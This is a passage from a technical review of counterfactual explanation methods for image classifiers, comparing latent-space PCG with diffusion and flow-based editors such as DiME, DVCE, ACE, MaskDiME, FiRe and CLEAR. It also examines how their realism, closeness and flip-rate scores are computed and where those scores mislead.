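With a small fixed weight, the energy pulls most endpoints back into the original class. A large fixed weight keeps more of them in the target class but leaves them further from the original image. The schedule that starts at 0.0001 does better than any fixed weight of 0.01 or more on all three measures. The distances cover only the images that stayed in the target class under every setting. These are at most 37% of the images and may be the easier cases.

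The starting example has a limited influence on the result. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG from 15 different examples for each original. When they turned cats into dogs, the average LPIPS distance between the 15 results was 21% of the distance between two random dogs and 23% of the distance between the starting examples. But the two most different results for one cat were typically 0.17 apart, while the average AFHQ counterfactual was 0.24 from its original. The choice of example still makes a visible difference relative to the size of the change, so it is sensible to run several examples and look for changes that recur.

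On an Nvidia H100 processor, PCG takes 3.4 minutes to process one 512 by 512 image with $T=10$. Plain latent descent takes 1.6 minutes. RSGD takes 5.7 minutes because it has to solve a system of equations with its metric at every step. For a 1,024 by 1,024 image, PCG takes 7.8 minutes with $T=10$. At the smaller size, its time rises to 7.2 minutes with $T=20$ and 10.9 with $T=25$, and its memory use grows from 23.4 gigabytes with $T=10$ to 27.3 with $T=25$. Longer paths change more gradually from image to image, but most of that gain comes by $T=8$ or 10.

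### Which directions the metric makes cheap

Zaher and colleagues explain PCG's results by its metric. They write that directions which robust training suppresses, such as adversarial perturbations, "are assigned high cost". The formula for the metric implies the opposite. A small image change $v$ costs

$$v^\top G_R\,v=\sum_k w_k\,\|J_{h_k}v\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the weighted squared change in the features. If robust training has taught the network to ignore $v$, then $J_{h_k}v$ is close to zero, and so is the cost.

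In the two-feature example, the score $s+10n-1$ has to rise by 1 to flip the class. Suppose the network's features depend only on the content feature $s$ and not on the faint pattern $n$. The perceptual distance of a change is then $\delta_s^2$, and the smallest change that flips the class is $(0,\,0.1)$, which alters only the pattern and has distance zero.

Now suppose the features are $(s,\,kn)$, where $k$ is the network's sensitivity to the pattern. The metric is diagonal with entries 1 and $k^2$, and the formula for the smallest change gives

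$$\delta=\left(\frac{k^2}{k^2+100},\;\frac{10}{k^2+100}\right).$$

| Features | Change in $s$ | Change in $n$ | Standard deviations along $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ only | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| $(s,\,n)$, the same as L2 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| $(s,\,10n)$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| $(s,\,100n)$ | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The metric assigns a large distance to a noise pattern only if its features respond strongly to that pattern, and a robust network is trained not to respond to it. The features of an ordinary network should therefore discourage noise better, but they do not solve the problem either. When Elliott and colleagues penalised changes in the features of an ordinary classifier, their perturbations stayed invisible.

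Measurements on real networks agree with the derivation. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) compared networks by the same matrix, $J^\top J$. For each of 100 photographs, they searched for two small distortions of equal length that best separated a set of standard and adversarially trained networks. The set included a ResNet-50 with the same robust training as PCG's, and the study examined nearly the same layers. Most layers of the standard networks were relatively more sensitive to a distortion that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were relatively more sensitive to smooth changes in colour, or in shading around edges. Because the comparison is relative, it does not show that noise adds no distance under a robust metric, and the first layers probably respond to some of it.

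The metric probably helps mainly by penalizing visible changes. If the pose, the background or the colour of the fur changes unnecessarily, the robust features change too, and the energy rises. This would help explain why PCG's images keep so much of the original, but not why the change that remains should show the target class.

Some of PCG's results also fit the derivation better than the explanation Zaher and colleagues give. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, the energy dominates, and the images that kept the target label were only 0.05 from their originals in LPIPS. This is about a quarter of the distance under the published schedule, and very little for a change from one animal to another. However, the realism scores at this setting are much better than those of REVISE, which is hard to reconcile with nearly unchanged animals. Zaher and colleagues show no pictures from this setting, so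 it remains unclear whether the animals visibly changed.

REVISE's robust distance in the table is also puzzling. Zaher and colleagues describe the REVISE images they show as adversarial examples that change no meaningful content, and a robust network should hardly respond to such changes. Yet the distance is 2.70, almost nine times that of PCG, which suggests visible artefacts or an error in the linear approximation.

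Even a network that responds to everything people see in its training photographs can treat very different images as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and changed the pixels until a network's activations at one layer matched those for a photograph. They asked people to assign the resulting image to one of 16 categories. For late layers of standard networks, people did little better than chance. Adversarially training the networks made the images easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder than photographs. Images matched at early layers were usually close to the photograph, which is a good reason to include early layers in the metric, as PCG does.

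In the same experiments, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the images was only 0.31 across 25 adversarially trained models, and was not statistically significant. A higher robustness score is therefore a poor reason to prefer one adversarially trained network over another.

One can also look directly at what the metric ignores. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) computed the image changes to which a network responds most and least, and measured how strong each had to be before people noticed it. To find the change with the largest response, they repeatedly multiplied a random image by $J^\top J$, without ever storing the matrix. To find the one with the smallest, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal and repeated the procedure. With ten observers and six photographs, they found that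 the early layers of a standard network, VGG16, predicted visibility better than the deeper ones. The changes that deep layers ignored were often easier for people to see.

For PCG, the relevant matrix is $G_Z$, which is only 512 × 512 for a StyleGAN code. An implementer can find the directions in which a step is shortest under $G_Z$, move the code along them and decode the result. If the classifier's label changes along one of these directions while the picture looks the same, the metric does not protect against that adversarial example.

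### What else keeps the endpoint meaningful

The generator already excludes many patterns. If the faint pattern $n$ is one of them, the only way to flip the label in the example is to change $s$. A generator that can produce $n$ weakly still limits changes to it somewhat, because a plain latent step moves the image mainly along the generator's strong directions. The printed algorithm takes plain steps, and Zaher and colleagues argue that correcting them with the inverse metric would bring no benefit, since the gradient of the energy already includes the Jacobians. The correction would not move the minimum, but it could change where a search of 500 steps ends. With a metric that ignores $n$, it could greatly amplify movement along $n$ and remove the limit the generator had imposed.

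Starting from a real example matters too, because the search then approaches the decision boundary from the target class's side. REVISE and the other baselines start at a cat and look for any change that produces the label "dog". PCG starts phase 2 with a real dog image as the endpoint of the path and makes that image more like the cat. As long as the endpoint keeps some of the features that made the dog recognisable, the label "dog" is based on something a viewer can see.

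Re-anchoring uses this start to shorten the path. In the two-feature example, let the original be $(0,0)$ and the real example, a face with a broad smile and no unusual pattern, be $(2,0)$. With $T=10$, the codes on the straight path have $s=0,\,0.2,\,\dots,\,2$. The label changes where $s$ passes 1, so the first re-anchoring moves the endpoint to 1.2. The new path has steps of 0.12, and the next re-anchoring moves the endpoint to 1.08. The endpoint then stays there because the next point towards the original, at 0.972, has the old label.

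The result, $(1.08,\,0)$, lies just past the boundary and shows a raised mouth with no added pattern. Finding it did not require a perceptual metric. Re-anchoring amounts to searching along a line between two real images that differ in content.

The gradient steps between re-anchorings can spoil this result. If the features don't depend on $n$, the energy keeps pulling $s$ towards zero but has no effect on $n$. The classification loss has a gradient along $n$ ten times as large as along $s$. Given enough steps and a generator that can produce the pattern, the endpoint would drift towards $(0,\,0.1)$, where the energy is zero. In this example, the adversarial answer scores better on the objective, and the search avoids it only because of its starting point, the generator and the limited number of steps. Running phase 2 for several thousand steps on real images would show whether the changes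 become less visible.

On photographs, the straight line between two codes can also pass through unconvincing blends of cat and dog, and re-anchoring might select one of them. The metric may well help here, because phase 1 replaces these blends with images that change more gradually.

### Whether any experiment changes only the metric

In the cleanest comparison of metrics, Zaher and colleagues interpolated between pairs of real images with the same generator and varied only how they measured distance. Straight paths in the latent space produced warped shapes, and pixel distance produced blends of the two images. The features of a standard ResNet-50 gave better results, but with fading and sudden changes of class. The robust features gave the smoothest transitions. This supports the metric's role in phase 1, although the evidence is a few chosen pictures. Both ends were real images and no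 classifier was involved, so the comparison cannot show whether the metric prevents adversarial endpoints.

A second experiment varied the layers and the robust network, including a vision transformer in place of the ResNet. Using both early and deep layers gave the best realism scores. Early layers alone gave the worst, but still scored far better than every baseline, so the rest of the procedure may account for much of the advantage over the baselines. Every network was robust, so the experiment did not compare robust metrics with an ordinary one.

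In the third comparison, Zaher and colleagues removed the robust metric and made the classifier robust instead. They ran plain latent descent on an AFHQ classifier they had fine-tuned from the same robust ResNet-50.

| Method | Classifier | R-LPIPS to original |
|---|---|---|
| Plain latent descent | Standard | 0.71 |
| Plain latent descent | Robust | 0.32 |
| PCG | Standard | 0.19 |

Making the classifier robust more than halved the distance, without a path or a perceptual metric. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients of robust classifiers follow visible features. In some images, the fur was still irregular or more of the animal had changed than necessary. The last two rows differ in the classifier, the metric, the starting point, the path and the re-anchoring, so the further drop to 0.19 cannot be attributed to any one of them.

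None of these experiments ran the full counterfactual search with a non-robust metric. Zaher and colleagues had already built a metric from standard ResNet-50 features for the interpolations, so the missing test needs little new code. It would keep the starting examples, the schedule and the re-anchoring, and replace the robust features first with standard features and then with pixels. A simpler control would skip the optimisation, decode points on the straight line between the original and the real example, and return the first image with the target label. If people found this control's images nearly as convincing as PCG's, the metric would matter less than the method's name suggests.

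### Conditions for relying on the method

The baselines in these comparisons are reimplementations. Zaher and colleagues wrote their own versions of RSGD and RSGD-C for StyleGAN because the code of Pegios and colleagues was not public. These versions use a deterministic metric with no uncertainty term. The version of REVISE follows PCG's schedule for $\lambda$, but pixel distance and feature energy have different scales, so the same $\lambda$ gives a different balance.

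Every method could also take up to 500 steps. Plain latent descent and the Riemannian methods have no term that penalizes distance from the original image. If they kept moving after the label changed, part of their distance from the original is due to not having a stopping rule like the one Dombrowski and colleagues use.

Zaher and colleagues limit their claims to searches in the latent space of a fixed generator. They did not compare PCG with diffusion methods or run a study with people. Their evidence that the images show the target class consists of selected pictures and of scores from neural networks, some of which are robust networks much like the one that defines the metric.

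The generator must be able to produce the kind of image under study. For animals and leaves, Zaher and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 from scratch, which took about 140 hours per model on H100 processors, and then trained an encoder. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) try to avoid this training time by using large pretrained generative models that need no task-specific retraining.

The robust network was adversarially trained only on changes to ImageNet photographs with an L2 length of up to 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that length shifts each value by about two grey levels, and the steps from a cat to a dog are much larger. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is most reliable when the generator and the robust network deal with similar images and the path has enough points. For leaves or tissue, the robust features should therefore first pass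 the test against specialists' judgments.

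## Editing with diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model can edit a photograph without an encoder. The procedure adds a chosen level of noise to the photograph, then removes the noise in small steps while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class. To keep the result close to the original, a method can add a distance term to the loss, use a low noise level, or restrict changes to a masked region. Most methods combine at least two of these.

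### What the noise removes

At step $t$, the noisy version of an image $x$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The diffusion model takes $z_t$ and returns the mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of a slightly less noisy image. To steer the result, one shifts the mean against the gradient of a loss $L$ and draws the next image from

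$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\;\Sigma(z_t)\big).$$

In the two-feature example, suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features and the denoiser returns its best estimate of the original values. For normally distributed data, this estimate multiplies each noisy value by v/(v + 0.25), where v is the feature's variance. On average, the raised mouth keeps 80% of its size and the faint pattern keeps 0.04%. With noise of only 0.01, the pattern keeps half. A low noise level therefore keeps the image closer to the original but also leaves more of an adversarial pattern in place.

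Another difficulty is that the classifier, having learned from clean images, gives poor gradients on noisy ones. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion methods differ mainly in how they solve this problem.

### DiME: a full denoising run at every step

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first of these methods, DiME:

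1. Add noise to the original up to step 60 of 200.
2. Compute the loss on a clean version of the image, and use its gradient, divided by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, for one guided step on the noisy image. The first clean version is the original itself.
3. Run the diffusion model from the new noisy image to the end without guidance. This gives the next clean version.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no noise remains. If the label has not changed, start again with a larger classification weight.

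The loss is a weighted sum of the classification loss (weight 8, 10 or 15), a perceptual distance (weight 30) and the L1 distance between the noisy image and the original (weight 0.05). Every step contains a shorter denoising run, so one counterfactual needs about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model.

On CelebA faces, DiME flipped 97.6% of labels for smiling and 98.9% for age. In a smaller test, it flipped 97.9% of labels, compared with 19.7% when it applied the classifier directly to the noisy images.

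The same test included a run without guidance, which changed the label of 8.6% of the faces. Among successful images, the average L1 distance from the original was 0.0492 without guidance and 0.0430 with DiME. The two averages cover different faces, but they suggest that noising and denoising cause much of the difference a viewer sees. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed changes to pendants and hands that probably had nothing to do with the classifier.

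### DVCE: an L1 distance and a cone

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted a method for any ImageNet classifier. Their method, DVCE, starts at step 100 of 200, so it destroys more of the original than DiME does. It replaces the inner denoising run with a one-step estimate of the clean image,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

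where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the diffusion model predicts. The guidance combines two gradients, each rescaled to length 1:

$$0.1\,\frac{\nabla\log P(t\mid\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla\log P(t\mid\hat x_0)\|_2}-0.15\,\frac{\nabla d(x,\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla d(x,\hat x_0)\|_2}.$$

In the probability, $t$ is the target class, and the distance $d$ is L1. DVCE multiplies this sum by the length of the predicted mean and by $\Sigma$ before adding it to the mean. This rescaling lets the same two weights work across images and classifiers.

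The weights also explain why the edits are sparse. The L1 gradient has the same size at every pixel value, so if we ignore the denoiser's Jacobian, the classifier can outweigh the distance term only where its gradient is more than 1.5 times its root-mean-square size. Everywhere else, the image drifts back towards the original.

With a standard classifier, this guidance still produced adversarial examples. A Swin transformer labelled an altered image of a ladybird "weevil" with 99% confidence, although the image had hardly changed. Combining a diffusion model with a distance term therefore does not guarantee a visible change.

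DVCE's remedy brings in a second, robust classifier. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the search follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the direction that lies 30° from $v$ on the side of $w$:

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Moving along $u$ always raises the target score of the classifier under study, at least for a small step. (The printed projection multiplies $u$ by the inner product of $u$ and $w$, which turns negative when $v$ and $w$ are more than 120° apart. An implementation should guard against this.)

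In the two-feature example, $v$ is $(1,10)$ and a robust gradient might be $(1,0)$. With the cone, the search direction becomes $(0.58,\,0.81)$. A step that flips the label then changes the mouth by 0.067 and the pattern by 0.093, which is still 9.3 standard deviations. The cone adds some visible content to the gradient, but the denoiser has to remove the rest of the pattern.

A wider cone produces clearer features but follows the studied classifier less closely. At angles up to 15°, the images often contained no features of the target class, so Augustin and colleagues chose 30° as a compromise. A viewer may reasonably ask whether the images explain the studied classifier or the robust one. When Augustin and colleagues used a different robust model, the images varied about as much as they did between random seeds, which suggests that the choice of robust model matters little. This is weaker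 evidence that the images explain the studied classifier, because all the robust models could favour the same features.

In the case of the "Granny Smith" shortcut, DVCE images for the robust model contained text-like marks, but those for two standard networks did not. The standard networks may have learned to ignore watermarks because their training set was larger, or the search may have missed the cue. The second explanation is plausible because Boreiko and colleagues' watermark had lowered the precision of a standard network trained on additional data.

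In a study with 20 participants and 44 edits per method, people saw meaningful target features in 62.0% of DVCE images and 48.4% of images from Boreiko and colleagues' L1.5 search. They called the change subtle in 45.0% and 50.6% of the images, respectively. Augustin and colleagues also report that DVCE images were further from the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.35 against 0.20. Both comparisons used a robust classifier, so neither tested the cone projection.

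### ACE: an attack through the denoiser

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2023. Their method, ACE, places the diffusion model in front of the classifier and attacks the two together. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(F(x')),t\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x),$$

where $F$ adds a little noise to the image and removes it again. On CelebA, $F$ uses the first 5 of 50 diffusion steps. The distance is L1 with $\lambda_d=0.001$ or L2 with $\lambda_d=0.1$, and the attack takes 50 gradient steps.

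The gradient passes back through the denoising steps, so the denoiser filters it. With noise of 0.5 in the two-feature example, the gradient $(1,10)$ becomes $(0.8,\,0.004)$. The smallest L2 change that flips the label is about $(1.25,\,0.006)$ before denoising and $(1.00,\,0.000)$ after denoising, which raises the mouth without adding the pattern. ACE needs no robust classifier, but the calculation depends on the amount of noise, which ACE keeps low to preserve the original image.

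A second stage repairs the parts of the image that need not have changed:

1. Take the absolute difference between the attacked image and the original, sum it over the colours and divide it by its largest value.
2. Widen the bright areas with a square of 15 by 15 pixels, and keep everything above a threshold, which is 0.15 on CelebA. This is the mask.
3. Add noise to the attacked image again. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

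(The printed algorithm adds the noise before it computes the difference, which would put noise into the mask. The description in the text has the right order.)

On CelebA, the attack followed by repainting left fewer artefacts than the attack alone. But on the larger CelebA-HQ faces, Jeanneret and colleagues found that repainting lowered similarity to the original from 0.92 to 0.89 for the smiling attribute. They measured this as the cosine similarity between the two images' features in a face-recognition network, where two random faces score 0.26.

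The choice of distance again affects the edits, with L1 giving small, local changes and L2 giving broader ones. For zebras and sorrel horses on ImageNet, the flip rate was 47% with L1 and 81% with L2. Some zebra-to-sorrel edits also added a stable-like background, which suggests that the classifier uses the setting as well as the animal.

### A mask as a distance

Later methods rely more heavily on masks. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced FastDiME, which is designed for edits such as removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray without changing the anatomy. It replaces DiME's inner denoising run with a one-step estimate of the clean image, and uses a mask based on pixel differences. RCSB (Sobieski et al., 2025) restricts the edit to a fixed region, selected with an attribution method, where the classifier is most sensitive.

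A mask is an extreme case of a distance, corresponding in the earlier notation to a diagonal matrix $G$ with infinite entries outside the mask and zeros inside. This rules out any change outside the mask and puts no penalty on changes inside it. Most of these methods add a perceptual or pixel distance, which penalizes changes inside the mask to some degree.

Restricting the edit to a small mask works well for a smile or a pacemaker, because the relevant pixels lie close together and the rest of the image can stay identical. A change in lighting, or in the stain on a tissue slide, alters every pixel a little. If a classifier relies on the overall colour of the stain, the natural counterfactual recolours the whole slide. A mask covering a tenth of the image rules out that edit, so the search has to recolour one patch, which no real slide would show, or flip the label through some other change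 inside the mask.

Age lies between these cases. Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that DiME preserved identity less well when editing age than when editing smiles because the classifier's gradient for age spreads over the whole face. A mask can also hide a shortcut that the classifier uses. The stable in ACE's edits could not have appeared if a mask had limited the changes to the zebra.

A mask does not keep adversarial patterns out either. For a linear classifier, restricting the change to the pixels inside a mask multiplies the smallest L2 change by the length of the full weight vector divided by the length of the part inside the mask. If the weights follow a bell curve, the tenth with the largest absolute values contains 44% of the squared length, so a mask that selects them makes the change only 1.5 times as long. In the earlier calculation with 150,528 values, the shift would rise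 from 1.7 grey levels everywhere to about 8 grey levels in a tenth of the image. A mask that selects the pixels with the largest gradients therefore selects the pixels where an attack needs the smallest change.

### MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR

Three methods from 2026, all from the Technical University of Denmark, recompute the mask during the search. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiME's starting point and loss weights but uses the one-step estimate. At each step, it selects the pixels with the largest classifier gradient (5% of pixels for smiles and 10% for most other tasks), then widens the selection slightly. A smaller mask inside this selection controls which changes enter the clean image given to the classifier. MaskDiME also multiplies the whole guidance gradient by 6.5 to 14, depending on the dataset.

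On CelebA smiles, strong guidance without a mask flipped every label but changed an average of 5.7 facial attributes. Adding the two masks reduced that average to 2.8 and still flipped every label. MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME.

*FiRe* mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise and makes up to 15 updates at that fixed noise level, rather than removing the noise gradually. After each update, a separately trained network predicts the clean image in one step. The loss weights the classification term at 1, a perceptual distance at 0.20 and a term against local artefacts at 0.01. One mask grows during the search so that earlier edits can continue, and a second, soft-edged mask limits which edits become visible. The search stops once the target probability reaches 0.85. Without this stopping rule, the flip rate on CelebA-HQ smiles stayed at 99.9%,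 but the edits changed 1.42 attributes on average instead of 1.22.

FiRe's tests also show that less noise does not always mean a closer image.

| Share of noise | Flip rate | Similarity to the original face | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 0.87 | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.87 | 2.20 |

*FiRe* attributes the low flip rate in the first row to low noise, which it says preserves the input but limits editing. The other two columns do not fit the claim that low noise preserves the input. This may be because the guidance grows with every update that fails to flip the label, so difficult images receive many strongly guided updates at a noise level too low to repair the damage.

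*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits latent codes instead of pixels. It uses a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity that carries noise to real data along a smooth path. It mixes 60% of the image's code with 40% noise and follows the velocity for 20 steps. Let $v$ now be that velocity and $u$ the push that would lower the classification loss. If part of $u$ runs against $v$, CLEAR weakens that part, and removes it completely once the cosine between $u$ and $v$ falls to −0.5. It doesn't change the part perpendicular to $v$, which could include much of an adversarial direction. The loss has no distance term. CLEAR instead keeps the edit close to the original through the starting noise and a mask, and finally pastes the original pixels back outside the mask.

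The next table gives results that Guo and colleagues, *FiRe*, and Zeng and colleagues report on CelebA-HQ faces of 256 by 256 pixels. Similarity is again the cosine between face-recognition features.

| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: similarity | Age: flip rate | Age: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 97.0% | 0.66 |
| ACE, L1 | at least 95% | 0.89 | at least 95% | 0.81 |
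| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.93 | 99.4% | 0.96 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 99.6% | 0.88 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 100.0% | 0.91 |

The differences among the last four rows are small, and most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, not from new runs. Some of those figures differ from the ones originally reported. The later tables list exactly 95.0% for ACE, but the original paper gives 95% only as a minimum for its experiments on faces and driving scenes. For ACE with L2 on CelebA age, Guo and colleagues list a flip rate of 77.5%, but Jeanneret and colleagues reported 99.35% for what appears to be the same set of images.

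High similarity is also hard to interpret when the edited attribute is age. A face aged by decades should look somewhat less like the original, so RCSB's similarity of 0.96 could reflect either a careful edit or a change to one small patch that flipped the label.

The gain in speed is clearer. FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals of 128 by 128 pixels in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took. However, FiRe first needs a clean-image network trained for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours on four processors for CelebA. CLEAR uses existing networks and was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on the larger face images.

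Beyond face images, *FiRe* compared methods on removing pacemakers from 512 by 512 pixel chest X-rays. FiRe and MaskDiME both flipped every label, with average L1 distances of 0.049 and 0.053, while DiME flipped 97.7% at a distance of 0.088. The methods differ more on ImageNet. For edits between sorrel horses and zebras, Guo and colleagues list flip rates of 99.7% for MaskDiME, 94.7% for RCSB, 57.8% for DVCE and zero for DiME. They acknowledge that noisy gradients can put MaskDiME's mask in the wrong place on such data.

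### Flows from one class to another

Flow models can also move an image to the target class without using classifier gradients at each step. LeapFactual (Cao and colleagues, 2025) works on the codes of a variational autoencoder. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), it runs a flow backwards from the image's code towards noise under the original class, then forwards under the target class, and repeats this "leap" as often as the dataset requires. The result's closeness to the original depends on how much of the image these passes preserve.

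CounterFlow instead learns a direct route between images. During training, it takes a batch of images that the classifier assigns to one class and pairs each with the nearest image in a batch from another class, as measured by the straight-line distance between their variational autoencoder codes. The flow learns the velocity that leads from each image to its partner, and an added classification loss pushes the result towards the new label. To explain a new image, CounterFlow only follows the learned velocity in pixel space, with no mask or distance term.

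The distance therefore affects the flow only through the training pairs. If a cat's nearest dog in the batch also stands on different ground, the flow learns from that difference too. It may reproduce any feature that separates the two classes in the data, even one the classifier ignores. Because the classifier sorts the training images and supplies part of the loss, each new classifier requires training a new flow.

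None of these methods labels the feature it changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* argues that people should also be able to see which concepts led to the classifier's answer.

### What an adversarial edit looks like here

Adversarial edits from diffusion methods tend to be smoother than ordinary attacks because denoising removes fine-grained patterns. Smooth changes can survive if the noise level is low. For example, a slight tint that varies across the data with a standard deviation of 0.2 keeps 80% of its strength after noise of 0.1 is added and the image is denoised, but only 14% after noise of 0.5. At a low noise level, a search can therefore change the classifier's label with a faint, natural-looking edit that viewers easily overlook.

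In ACE's driving scenes, the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down, and ACE flipped 99.9% of these decisions. Jeanneret and colleagues had to enlarge parts of the pictures to make the changes visible, and found that ACE had added traffic-light colours to buildings. An auditor learns from this that the classifier responds to such colours in the wrong place, but someone who looks at the whole street scene may see no change.

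A second run with the same starting noise and random draws, but with the classification weight set to zero, can make such edits easier to find. Subtracting its result from the counterfactual removes most of what the denoiser changed by itself, and multiplying the difference by ten shows where the classifier's guidance acted. If only a faint tint or a patch of texture appears, one can add it to other photographs and see whether their labels change too.

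## Scoring realism, closeness and validity

Most recent papers on diffusion methods score their images with the protocol that Jeanneret and colleagues used for ACE. The classifier being explained is a DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network. It labels faces from CelebA (128 by 128 pixels) or CelebA-HQ (256 by 256) as smiling or not and as young or old. Guo and colleagues add three pairs of similar ImageNet classes: sorrel horse and zebra, Persian and Egyptian cat, cougar and cheetah. The papers reuse the same trained face classifiers, so differences in scores come from the explanation methods.

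Tuning affects the comparison. With DiME's default settings, Jeanneret and colleagues obtained the target label for only 41% of CelebA-HQ faces. After they raised the scale of its loss, the share rose to 97%.

### Flip rate

For $N$ originals with target classes $t_i$ and counterfactuals $x_i'$, the flip rate is

$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i')=t_i\big].$$

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, give a version of the validity score that counts every image whose label changed. With two classes, this is the same as counting the images that changed to the target class, but with more classes it also counts images that changed to the wrong one.

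A method's other scores can also depend on which images it flips. Jeanneret and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with only the successful counterfactuals, and Hvilshøj and colleagues compute every score except the flip rate on successful counterfactuals alone. For these scores, a method that fails on difficult images is judged only on the easy ones. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give the extreme case of a method that flips only one simple image, with a very sparse edit, and gets an excellent sparsity score.

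### FID and its split version

FID passes two sets of images through an Inception network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, FID is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and an artefact raises it by 1. FID is 1 if every counterfactual has the artefact, but only 0.012 if one in ten has it. A method can therefore produce artefacts in a tenth of its images with little effect on its FID.

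FID also doesn't account for which counterfactual belongs to which original. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a good generator could score well with realistic images unrelated to the inputs.

The usual FID protocol compares counterfactuals with their own originals, and a small edit leaves most pixels unchanged. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this a strong bias. Their split version, sFID, randomly divides the originals into two halves, makes counterfactuals from one half and compares them with the other. It repeats this ten times and averages the results.

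Splitting the data, as sFID does, can change the results considerably. For age on CelebA-HQ, Guo and colleagues report an FID of 4.9 for RCSB and 18.7 for DiME, but their sFID values are nearly equal, at 27.3 and 27.8. RCSB's low FID was probably due largely to the pixels it left unchanged. MaskDiME scores best of the three on both metrics, with an FID of 4.4 and an sFID of 19.4.

Even sFID does not penalize a method that returns the originals unchanged. Such a method would get the same score as two random halves of the real photographs compared with each other, which is above zero because the samples are finite. Smaller samples raise this score, so an sFID from a few hundred ImageNet photographs cannot be compared with one from thousands of faces.

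Zaher and colleagues instead compute FID by comparing counterfactuals with real images of the target class. If a cat image is meant to become a dog but still looks like a cat, it counts as unrealistic. Their FID therefore partly measures validity, and its values are not comparable with those from the face protocol.

### Closeness, identity and attributes

Pixel distances and LPIPS compare each counterfactual with its original and count all changes, whether or not the new label required them. The protocol also uses LPIPS to measure diversity, as the average distance between counterfactuals of the same image made with different random seeds. Guo and colleagues measured 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for MaskDiME and 0.02 for ACE with L1. They attribute DiME's high value to changes in irrelevant background regions, so its diversity score partly reflects a lack of closeness to the original images.

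For faces, a recognition network can check whether the edit preserved the person's identity. Face verification accuracy (FVA) is the share of pairs of original and edited images that the network classifies as the same person. Jeanneret and colleagues found this yes-or-no decision too coarse for small edits and proposed using the cosine similarity between the two images' features instead. On CelebA smiles, DiME and ACE have similar FVA (98.3% and 99.9%) but differ more clearly in cosine similarity (0.73 and 0.87). Recognition networks learn to match photographs taken under different conditions, so changing the background or expression may barely affect either score.

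For other images, Jeanneret and colleagues compute the score from the features of SimSiam, a network trained without labels. The score leaves little room to distinguish methods on street scenes, where DiME reaches 0.95 and ACE 1.0, since a traffic-light colour on a distant building takes up only a tiny part of the scene.

The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) uses a separate network to predict CelebA's facial attributes for both images, then counts the predictions that differ. A probability that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 can count as a full change, while one that moves from 0.51 to 0.99 counts as none. MNAC also ignores anything outside the labelled attributes. *FiRe* describes the score as a count of non-target attributes, whereas Guo and colleagues include all modified attributes. If the target attribute counts, adding a genuine smile should change at least one prediction, so a mean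 below one suggests that the separate network often found no smile.

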